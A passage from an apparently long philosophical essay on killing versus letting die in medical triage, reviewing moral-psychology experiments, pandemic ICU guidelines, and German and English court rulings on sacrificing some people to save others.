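| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% risk of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 81% |

A consequentialist would favor every plan, and an absolutist would reject the first three. Since only 27% favored killing 99 to save 100, at most about a quarter of these people judged as consequentialists. Since 80% favored killing one to save a hundred, at most about a fifth were absolutists. That leaves at least about half whose answers depended on the numbers. These estimates are rough because only about 27 people judged each plan.

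In a second experiment, the plan always saved two people for each one it killed. Support was 49% for killing 1 to save 2, 48% for killing 10 to save 20, and 59% for killing 100 to save 200. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to detect modest effects. People seem to care mainly about how many lives each killing saves. A threshold deontologist needs the same idea to block the hospital's sum over 167 years.

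Ryazanov and colleagues then replaced Harry's plan with a more detailed story. A missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below. Support for killing one to save two rose from 49% to 80%. The researchers discuss whether concrete details make people more confident. But the stories also differ in that Harry's plan needs the bystander to die, while Bob's rocket would work just as well if the field were empty. The use account and double effect would therefore also predict the rise.

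A third experiment used the missile story to test some of the puzzles about risk. Its 616 participants judged versions in which Bob's rocket might kill many people or would certainly kill a few. For example, the rocket had either a 1% chance of killing a hundred people or a 100% chance of killing one. Support depended on the expected number of deaths, and the probability made no reliable difference. Ex ante contractualists should find the 1% version much easier to justify, because each person in the field faces only a 1% risk. Participants judged more like a threshold deontologist who multiplies the number of deaths by their probability.

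Participants did not treat uncertain benefits in the same way. In the last experiment, 603 people judged whether Bob should kill someone to protect others from a missile that might miss them. One version compared saving five people from certain death with protecting 500 from a 1% chance of death. Across all the versions, 84% favored firing when the missile was sure to hit, but only 40% did when the chance was 1%, although the expected number of lives saved was the same.

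Doctors who turn A away for patients who may never arrive are taking a similar gamble, though they are not killing A. If people judge the two gambles alike, they will be more willing to turn A away for six patients already in the corridor than for a one in five chance that thirty will arrive. A consequentialist who counts only lives sees no difference between these two cases.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that threshold deontology fits the whole set of judgments better than absolutism or consequentialism does, but add that their data do not show that people actually reason this way. The data also cannot distinguish threshold deontology from the weighted form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* also rejects the idea that ordinary people follow an unconditional ban, but suggests that fairness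 and a commitment to cooperate may explain their decisions better.

### Choosing between patients

None of these experiments measured what people think about refusing someone a bed. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 109 people, mostly Americans, about which of two newborns should get the only free bed in an intensive-care unit. For each of 20 pairs, respondents could admit either baby or toss a coin.

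Most people chose the baby who would benefit more, especially when the difference was large. When the babies' chances of survival were 60% and 20%, 93% chose the baby with the better chance. When the chances were 51% and 49%, only 53% did. When one baby would live to 41 and the other to 40, two-thirds preferred to toss a coin. Many people seem to value giving patients an equal chance, but not enough to give up a large benefit.

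The questions about cost come closest to the base case. The researchers set a fixed budget and explained that treating the baby whose care cost less would leave money to save more babies. Most respondents chose that baby, even when the choice was between saving one baby and saving two. Parents were more likely than other respondents to toss a coin in that case.

Arora and colleagues also asked about a lifeboat that can reach either five drowning people or one, which tests Taurek's view directly. Of the 90 people who answered, 88 chose to save the five and two chose to toss a coin. The participants were recruited online and paid a dollar each, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but the result leaves little doubt that Taurek's conclusion is unusual. The survey did not offer a weighted lottery, so it does not show how many people would give the single person a one in six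 chance.

Surveys that ask about health budgets have produced less utilitarian answers. In one survey, run in Norway and repeated in the United States, people gave priority to more severely ill patients even if treatment would help them less. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may think more about outcomes when they face two particular patients in an emergency.

*Allocating health care resources* describes an experiment with 162 participants, in which the rule of maximizing total health received the least support. More than 60% of the written comments included the idea that nobody should go entirely without treatment. One participant wanted total health to be high but never chose the allocation that maximized it, because it would leave one person much worse off than the other.

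This counts against the claim that people simply add up benefits, but it does not show that they accept limited aggregation. People may want to help everyone a little because they dislike inequality, whatever they think about weighing headaches against deaths. The wish to leave nobody out also does not help in the base case, because the hospital cannot divide the 60 days so that all seven survive.

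People find triage during a pandemic harder to judge. In *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19*, participants answered seven moral questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose 50 more often than any other value, especially on triage. The researchers think many people were unsure or felt they knew too little. If so, officials should be careful about describing an average answer near the middle as public support for a compromise.

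A more realistic setting may not change people's moral judgments. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* compared a triage dilemma about scarce oxygen in the pandemic with a less realistic version about antibiotics, and found no difference in moral responses. The paper cautions that both versions described a medical decision at a time when the pandemic was on everybody's mind.

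There is less evidence on whether people think withdrawing a scarce treatment is worse than withholding it. The public discussions mentioned earlier do not show what people would say about A, who is certain to recover if left in the bed. Arora's respondents chose between two babies who were both waiting, so they never had to withdraw treatment from either.

### Judging without knowing which patient you are

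The philosopher John Rawls proposed that we should choose the principles of a just society as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing our own place in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied this method to particular dilemmas. Participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

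People who had first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real decision about which charity to support. The researchers found that neither probabilistic reasoning nor taking other people's perspectives explained the effect.

In two follow-up experiments, with 414 and 1,276 participants, people decided whether younger or older patients should have priority for scarce ventilators. Older participants normally opposed favoring the young, but they supported it after reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which patient they would be. This is quite strong evidence that self-interest had influenced their opposition.

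Arora and colleagues asked respondents to choose a hospital policy as if their own future child would need intensive care, without knowing whether the child would have the better or the worse prognosis. Behind this veil of ignorance, 89% chose to admit the baby with a 60% chance over the one with a 20% chance, compared with 93% in the ordinary version. The veil probably made no difference because nearly everyone already favored the better outcome. It can change more answers when people hesitate to harm someone, or when their own age group would lose.

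In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism. They reason that if people choose to save the greater number when they don't know how they will be affected, their opposition to doing so in ordinary cases looks like bias.

A deontologist can accept the results and reject this conclusion. Someone who might be any of the six people in Footbridge has a five in six chance of survival if the man falls and a one in six chance if he doesn't, so she has a selfish reason to favor pushing. But the veil also hides the fact that the man on the bridge is in no danger, one of the facts the constraint is about. Kowalczyk's suitcases raise the same question. If a deontologist would not push a suitcase, the fact that participants behind a veil would do so gives her no reason to change her mind.

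The method works better for the ventilator experiments. Nobody thinks their own age is a good reason to favor a policy for everyone, so hiding it removes a bias but nothing that matters morally.

### Whether the causes of a judgment discredit it

Joshua Greene and other psychologists explain many of these results with a dual-process model. On this model, people who reject pushing the man usually do so because of a quick, emotional response, while people who accept it have reasoned more slowly about the consequences. Some philosophers and psychologists use the model to argue against deontology:

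1. People judge pushing more harshly partly because of features such as physical contact with the victim.
2. These features make no moral difference.
3. So the judgment that pushing is wrong gives us little reason to believe that it is wrong.

There is plenty of evidence that people's judgments about sacrificing one person to save others depend on how the case is set up and presented. In an experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, the odds that people would sacrifice one person to save five were five times greater when they could use a switch than when they had to push someone. Fuller descriptions of the case also made people more willing to act. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone they feel physically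 closer to. The order in which people read the cases influences academic philosophers about as much as other academics, so expertise gives little protection against this effect.

A deontologist can agree that a doctor's distance from A is irrelevant and still defend the constraint with cases that do not involve touching anybody. In Foot's gas case, the staff only have to start making the gas. In Loop, the man in blue throws the same switch as in Switch, yet fewer people want him to. To discredit these judgments, a critic would have to assume that it makes no moral difference whether we kill someone or whether we use them. Deontologists deny this, and an experiment cannot settle it because it is a moral claim. It is much more plausible that physical contact makes no moral difference than that using people makes none.

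The dual-process model is also in dispute. Several researchers have failed to replicate the finding that people give fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that time pressure and mental distraction stopped making a difference when one death would save hundreds, so accepting a killing does not always take effort. The evidence in *Dual processes and moral conflict* suggests that people who reject the sacrifice notice the conflict with saving more lives, even when they are distracted.

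Eight studies found that people with greater reasoning ability tend to prefer utilitarian solutions. But Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences. Academic philosophers have had more time than most people to reflect on Footbridge, and more than twice as many oppose pushing as favor it. *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* largely grants that deontological judgments come from intuition but denies that deliberation is distinctively utilitarian. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes the dual-process model's assumptions more generally.

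If sensitivity to irrelevant features discredits a judgment, the same objection applies to judgments that favor saving the greater number. Older people's views about ventilators depended on their own interests. People who had supported Bob stopped doing so when the benefit became uncertain, although a consequentialist thinks that only the expected number of lives should matter. A critic who relies on our confidence that Janik should kill one person to save millions uses the same kind of evidence as Thomson.

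The critics have a better argument when they explain the judgment about killing itself, not just its sensitivity to contact. Brand-Ballard suggested that we condemn killing more than letting die because we have many more chances to profit from killing. If that is the whole explanation, we would feel this way whether or not killing was harder to justify. A deontologist then could not treat the feeling as independent evidence for the constraint and would need a separate reason for it, such as Kamm's idea of inviolability.

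Consequentialists need a similar defense. The principle that we should always do what has the best results also seems plausible partly because of how people came to think about morality. They find it far less plausible when they see what it requires, such as killing 99 people to save 100, as Harry plans to do.

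## Triage in hospitals and in the courts

Hospitals, governments and courts have had to decide real cases like the imaginary ones in these experiments, or write rules for them. Their decisions show what people with that responsibility have allowed and what they have forbidden.

### A conscious patient on a scarce machine

Smolenski (2023), in *Involuntary Withdrawal*, describes RD, an unvaccinated 32-year-old man with diabetes and obesity who entered hospital with severe COVID-19 pneumonia. When he got worse, his doctors connected him to an ECMO machine, which does the work of the heart and lungs. Only 264 of the more than 6,000 hospitals in the United States offer this treatment. The doctors hoped it would keep RD alive until he could have a double lung transplant, but the transplant committee turned him down because he had poor prospects of recovery and no family or friends to support him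 afterwards.

RD was awake and comfortable, and he wanted to stay on the machine. He told the hospital's ethicists that he was not ready to die, and he was alarmed by the idea that doctors could disconnect him without his consent.

His doctors thought further treatment was futile, because he would almost certainly never leave intensive care. They also thought it unfair, because the hospital routinely refused ECMO patients from other hospitals for lack of machines and staff, and about 90% of those it refused would die.

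The argument from fairness resembles the case for taking A out of the bed, but it was much easier to make against RD, since he would not recover however long he kept the machine. The patients whom the hospital refused were also already ill, so they had stronger claims than people who might fall ill next month. Even so, we cannot tell from the 90% figure how many lives RD's machine could have saved, because some patients die on ECMO too. If half survived on ECMO, for example, each patient admitted in RD's place would have had a 50% chance of survival instead of 10%.

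The ethicists kept the two arguments apart. Smolenski writes that hospitals do not let very ill patients die just to free their beds, so the hospital's ethics committee had to decide only whether continuing treatment was medically inappropriate. The doctors could have disconnected RD against his will if the committee had agreed with them. It declined to agree, largely because he had the capacity to make his own decisions. He died a few weeks later when a clot formed in the machine's circuit.

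RD's capacity is a good answer to the charge of futility, because if he understood his situation and still valued his life in intensive care, the machine was giving him something worth having. His capacity does not answer the charge of unfairness, because the patients the hospital refused presumably wanted to live too. An argument from capacity would also give less protection to an unconscious patient with the same prospects. The committee did not need to decide whether disconnecting RD would have counted as killing him.

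Georgina Campelia and Thomas Cunningham, who edit the series in which the essay appeared, defend the decision. They think it is hard to call a treatment inappropriate when it gives a patient a longer life that he values. They also warn that a committee considering scarcity at the bedside may act on unconscious bias, because it is judging one patient rather than everyone who needs the machine. Yet they accept that keeping RD on ECMO meant denying it to people who could have recovered, and they call this a failure of justice. They think the remedy may belong in general policy, but say hospitals rarely write such a policy because the will to do so fades along with the distress of each case.

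Even if a policy applied to everyone and doctors warned patients of it on admission, somebody would still have to disconnect a conscious man who objected. If doing that wrongs him, adopting the policy in advance does not obviously make it right. Frick similarly thought that a fair lottery does not settle what researchers may do to the person it picks.

### Rules for a shortage

In the spring of 2020, many organizations wrote policies of this kind in a few weeks. Perin and De Panfilis (2021), in *Among equity and dignity*, reviewed 22 European guidelines published between March and May. Fourteen stressed equal treatment, ten stressed getting the most benefit from scarce resources, and some did both. Despite these differences, the usual rule was to prefer the patient with the best prognosis. Most guidelines also forbade choosing by gender, ethnicity or religion.

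These rules take the number of lives saved into account when deciding whom to admit, but they do not permit killing. Under one British framework, staff were to take no active steps to end or shorten anyone's life, but could be right to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The framework evidently did not class withdrawal as killing.

The guidelines differed much more on patients already receiving care. Most did not explicitly distinguish between withholding and withdrawing treatment. Two explicitly allowed doctors to take intensive care from a patient with a poor prognosis if someone with a better one needed it. One of these came from the University of Tartu in Estonia, which also held that arriving earlier should give a patient no advantage. Spain's health ministry, by contrast, wanted hospitals to save as many lives as they could while continuing any treatment they had begun. Belgium's intensive-care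 society accepted "first come, first served" between equally urgent patients, but the Swiss guidelines rejected it.

*Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues, 2020) reports that a commission of 26 experts in Israel, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and representatives of Judaism, Islam and Christianity, agreed unanimously on the general principles but found withdrawing treatment the hardest question. In a shortage, hospitals should save as many people as possible, and only medical prospects could justify treating patients unequally. If a patient in intensive care deteriorated until survival was very unlikely, doctors should consider moving the patient to an ordinary ward to make room, and not giving any more intermittent treatment, such as dialysis.

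The commission's members split roughly evenly on switching off a ventilator. They made no decision because Israel had no shortage at the time and stopping a ventilator appeared to be illegal there. They promised to meet again if the need arose.

The commission's position may look inconsistent, because moving someone out of intensive care or stopping dialysis can also lead to death. But each session of dialysis is a new treatment that doctors can decline to start, whereas a ventilator runs until someone stops it. People who think withdrawing treatment is worse than withholding it can therefore accept ending dialysis but resist removing a ventilator. Those who see no moral difference, such as Cameron and colleagues, will think the commission made survival depend on how a machine works.

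The Dutch rules protect patients already in treatment more firmly. Abma, Olthuis and colleagues explain in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (2023) that the rules become legally binding if the health ministry declares a severe national shortage. Doctors first exclude patients who do not meet the medical criteria or are too frail. They then compare the rest by chance of survival and expected length of stay. If there are still too many patients, priority goes to health workers who caught COVID-19 when protective equipment was scarce, then to younger age groups, and finally to whoever wins a draw. Patients already in intensive care do not have to compete for a place as long as they still have a reasonable chance of survival.

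In the United States, a University of Pittsburgh framework turned the comparison into a score. In its 2020 version, a patient gets one to four points for the severity of their organ failure, which helps to predict whether they will leave hospital alive. Doctors add two points if other illnesses are likely to shorten the patient's life substantially, or four if they are likely to be fatal within a year. Patients with the lowest totals come first. Someone with fairly mild organ failure (two points) and advanced cancer (four) would score six and come after someone with worse organ failure (three) and no other illness. A triage team reviews patients during treatment and may withdraw it from those who have become much worse if others are waiting.

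| Rules | What decides admission | When a patient may lose the place |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tartu | Prognosis | The prognosis is poor and someone with a better one needs the place |
| Spanish health ministry | Severity and short-term prospects | Treatment already begun should continue |
| Israeli commission | Chance that treatment will succeed | Survival is very unlikely, but no decision on ventilators |
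| Dutch guidelines | Survival, length of stay, then age group and lots | No reasonable chance of survival remains |
| Pittsburgh framework | A score for organ failure and other illnesses | The patient has become much worse |

None of these rules would take the bed from A, who is certain to recover in it. They let doctors remove a patient because the patient's own prospects are poor, but not because the patient needs the bed for a long time. The practical dispute has therefore been about people like John, the 75-year-old with less than a 10% chance of survival, while philosophers have argued about the harder case of patients like A.

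A's chance of admission depends on when A arrives. If A and the first of the six arrived together, the Dutch rules would appear to favor the other patient, because A needs the longer stay. But in the case, A arrives just before the first of the six. If A is the only patient remaining after the medical checks, the Dutch rules give A the bed. A then keeps it for 60 days, and the six die.

The Dutch rules do not rely on forecasts, because they compare only patients whom doctors have referred. But they give a difference of a few minutes more weight than five lives. Eyal and Williams's argument for refusing patients like A would require a rule that allowed doctors to hold a bed for people who have not arrived.

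### Whether ranking patients wrongs them

Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson wrote that there are no egalitarians in a pandemic. Miller Tate (2022), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Pandemic Rationing*, grants that this is roughly true of the official guidelines but thinks the guidelines are wrong. Suppose one bed is free, and the doctors give it to Yusuf because he has a better chance of survival than Xenia. In Miller Tate's view, they have wronged Xenia, even if choosing this way saves more lives on average.

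He argues that both patients stand to gain the same benefit, survival. The bed is more likely to save Yusuf, but a probability is not itself a benefit. Xenia therefore has as strong an interest in the bed as Yusuf, as long as it gives her some chance of survival, and the doctors should toss a coin to give them equal chances of getting it. The loser suffers a terrible harm, but nobody has treated their claim as less important.

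If Yusuf has a 90% chance and Xenia 10%, choosing Yusuf saves 0.9 lives on average and tossing a coin saves 0.5. Miller Tate accepts that more people would die under his policy, because he thinks that avoiding wrongful harm may matter more than avoiding harm as such. He also worries that when patients are ranked, disabled and elderly people, and communities with more chronic illness, will lose out most often.

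His claim about interests is hard to accept in full. If Xenia had to choose between a treatment with a 90% chance of saving her and one with a 10% chance, she would have a much stronger interest in getting the better one. So a treatment's chance of working seems to affect how strong someone's interest in it is. However, his worry about the distribution of deaths does not depend on his claim about interests. Someone could answer that worry with a weighted lottery or by ignoring small differences in prognosis.

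Agreement among hospitals is weak evidence that ranking by survival is right, because the officials who wrote the guidelines had other reasons to choose it. Miller Tate notes that policymakers usually avoided ranking patients by life expectancy or quality of life because they thought this would be unlawful discrimination, and because doctors can estimate short-term survival more reliably. These are sensible reasons for a public body, but they reflect what a hospital can defend and measure as well as what it owes each patient.

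Miller Tate also thinks patients already in treatment have a strong claim to stay. He argues that once Yusuf is in the bed, later patients have no claim to it, because doctors could meet such a claim only by violating Yusuf's rights. On this view, the six have no claim to a bed that A already occupies.

### Eight teams apply the same rules

Even a rule that everyone accepts is fair only if different doctors apply it in the same way. Abma and colleagues tested the Dutch rules between March and May 2021, when hospitals might soon have needed them. They gave files on invented patients to eight triage teams in four hospitals. Each team ranked eight patients in the order they would get a bed. Four teams used one set of files and the other four used another.

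The rankings were mostly similar. With the first set, for instance, all four teams gave the first bed to a 17-year-old who had attempted suicide and the second to a woman who had just given birth. Abma and colleagues suggest that the criteria tend to favor the same patients, since those who are likely to survive are often younger and need shorter stays. The teams agreed less on the second set.

| Patient in the second set | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
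|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 21, infected at an illegal party | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Woman, 22, after an eighth suicide attempt | 1st | 6th | 1st | Not admitted |
| Man, 40, with Down syndrome | 3rd | 3rd | Not admitted | 4th |
| Woman, 63, with no other illness | Not admitted | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Intensive-care doctor, 64 | Not admitted | 4th | Not admitted | 3rd |

Some of these differences have an innocent explanation. Hospital 1 could give one breathing treatment outside intensive care, so its COVID-19 patients had less need of a bed there. But the team in Hospital 2 put the 22-year-old last among the patients it admitted, although the rules gave her the first bed. Two teams ranked the man with Down syndrome lower because they expected him to take longer to come off the ventilator. The rules consider length of stay, but they also require doctors to treat disabled patients equally,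 so it is unclear whether the teams followed or broke them.

The clearest disagreement was about patients' chances of survival. Under the Dutch rules, a better chance gives a patient priority only if the difference is at least 20%, and the teams regularly disagreed about whether two patients differed by that much. One team judged that a pregnant woman of 40 had clearly better chances than the other COVID-19 patients, while another could not be sure and drew lots between her and a man of 54. Most teams relied on the intensive-care specialist's estimate to decide, although several specialists admitted that they found it hard to predict what would happen to an individual.

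Some participants used this uncertainty to reach the result they preferred. One specialist described two patients whose estimated chances differed by 10%. One wanted to fight, and the other did not want a long rehabilitation. The specialist said that "by carefully considering the story you turn it into 20%", so the doctors could avoid drawing lots. Alexander's police pushed a case over a moral threshold by luring an extra person toward the bomb, and this triage team could do the same by adjusting an estimate. Another participant had no objection to lots, because doctors are often wrong about a patient's prospects.

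The experiment was small, and none of the participants was deciding about a real person under pressure. Thresholds may still be useful, since the rankings would probably have varied more if each team had followed only its own judgment. But the experiment counts against the idea that a number makes a decision precise. A threshold deontologist who allowed doctors to kill one visitor to save a thousand people would also depend on someone's estimate of how many would survive, and that person might already have a view about what to do.

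### Courts on killing to save others

Triage rules do not directly address the ban on killing, but two courts have had to decide whether the law could allow some people to be killed, by violence or surgery, to save others.

The German case concerned hijacked aircraft. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when a man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. The act let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. Six people who often flew complained that the state could now deliberately kill them.

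In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down on two grounds. The federation had no authority to use the armed forces with military weapons in this way, and where innocent people were on board, the power was incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects by killing them "as a means to save others".

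They rejected the main arguments for making an exception:

- Passengers do not agree to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea a preposterous fiction.
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. Nor could anyone on the ground be sure that they were doomed.
- Passengers do not become part of the weapon because hijackers have control of the plane.
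- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The judgment comes close to a side constraint, because the judges' reasoning does not depend on the number of people on the ground. But their idea of using someone is wider than the use account's. Shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if the passengers vanished, so by Thomson's test nobody is using the passengers. The judges had no objection in principle to shooting down an aircraft that was empty or carried only the attackers. The killing account explains the verdict on the passengers more simply.

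The judges did not decide how the criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. Because the act dealt with lesser emergencies, they also left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state and its legal order. Nozick similarly declines to say whether constraints still apply in a catastrophe, though the judges' possible exception depends on the kind of attack rather than the number of deaths.

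The English case concerned twin girls whom the court called Jodie and Mary. They were joined at the lower abdomen. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's heart, which pumped blood for both of them through a shared artery. Without surgery, Jodie's heart would fail and both girls would die, probably within three to six months. Surgeons could separate them and give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused the surgery. The hospital in Manchester asked the courts whether it could operate lawfully.

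The trial judge decided that the operation to separate the twins could go ahead. He described it as withdrawing Mary's blood supply, by analogy with cases in which courts had let doctors stop feeding a patient. The Court of Appeal reached the same result on 22 September 2000, in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), but rejected that description. It held that cutting into Mary's body was a positive act and had to be justified as one.

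This fits the baseline account of killing. The surgeons had not been supplying Mary's blood, so they could not claim that they were only ending their own help. A defender of the trial judge might answer that Jodie was supplying the blood and that the surgeons were acting for her.

The Court of Appeal justified the operation as an act of necessity. The operation's purpose was to save Jodie, and the judges refused to treat the surgeons' knowledge that Mary would die as an intention to kill her. Lord Justice Ward added that the doctors had a duty to each girl and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also argued that although Mary was blameless, her body was slowly killing Jodie, so the surgeons could act in something like self-defense on Jodie's behalf. He compared this to shooting a six-year-old who was firing at everyone in a school playground.

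Ward denied that the court was valuing one girl's life above the other's, and compared what the operation could do for each. A critic can fairly object that the comparison favored Jodie because she was the healthier twin. But the choice was between one death and two, and Mary would die soon either way.

He was anxious to prevent doctors from relying on the case more widely, and he limited it to situations in which:

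1. it is impossible to save one person without bringing about another's death;
2. the other person's continued existence will inevitably kill the first within a short time;
3. the first can live independently, and the other cannot under any circumstances.

A healthy visitor whose body contains a cure fails the second and third conditions, so the judgment does not support killing A to save the six. It would not support cutting up the young man in Transplant either. Lord Justice Brooke pointed out that the surgeons would not be transplanting any organ from Mary to Jodie.

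The two courts treated similar arguments differently. The German court gave no weight to the possibility that the passengers might be doomed, but Mary's hopeless condition was essential to the English decision. The German judges also refused to count innocent passengers as part of a threat, while Ward was willing to defend Jodie against an innocent threat. Part of the explanation may be that Mary's own body was harming Jodie, whereas the passengers were inside the thing that endangered others. The courts' tasks also differed, since the German judges were reviewing a general power that a minister would use within minutes on unreliable information. The English judges had medical evidence about two particular children and could confine their permission to them.

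Ward also insisted that his was "a court of law, not of morals". A judge's decision has to fit statutes and earlier cases. A ruling is therefore good evidence of what a legal system permits, but it need not change the mind of someone who thinks the surgeons wronged Mary.

### Germany's ban on reallocation

During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might pass them over for intensive care in triage. On 16 December 2021, the court held that lawmakers had a duty to protect them. Lawmakers responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect on 14 December 2022.

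According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section applied when an infectious disease at least partly caused a shortage of intensive care. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. As a rule, two experienced intensive-care doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also banned reallocation, which Germans call "ex-post triage" because it happens after the first allocation.

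Section 5c would have protected A more than the Dutch rules do. It did not permit length of stay as a criterion, so A and a patient who needed ten days would have had equal claims to a bed at admission if both were certain to survive. Once admitted, A could have kept the bed for all 60 days, whoever came later.

Intensive-care and emergency doctors challenged the section, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court held that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession, which only a valid law may do, and that it was invalid because the states, not the federation, have the power to regulate triage. The court rejected the doctors' complaint that the section also violated their freedom of conscience, because this complaint did not concern any specific treatment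 decision.

The judges therefore did not decide whether a ban on reallocation is compatible with the rest of the constitution. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organizations, stressed that the judges had not found the ban wrong in substance. In 2006, the court had also found that the federation lacked the necessary power, but it still ruled on the passengers' dignity.

The medical chamber in Bremen, whose board had opposed the ban since 2022, welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement on doctors' freedom to choose treatments. Two days later, the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities called on the states to agree quickly on uniform protections in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). The court's 2021 order still requires lawmakers to protect disabled patients, but each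 state could now pass its own rules, so a patient like A might be protected in some states' hospitals but not in others.
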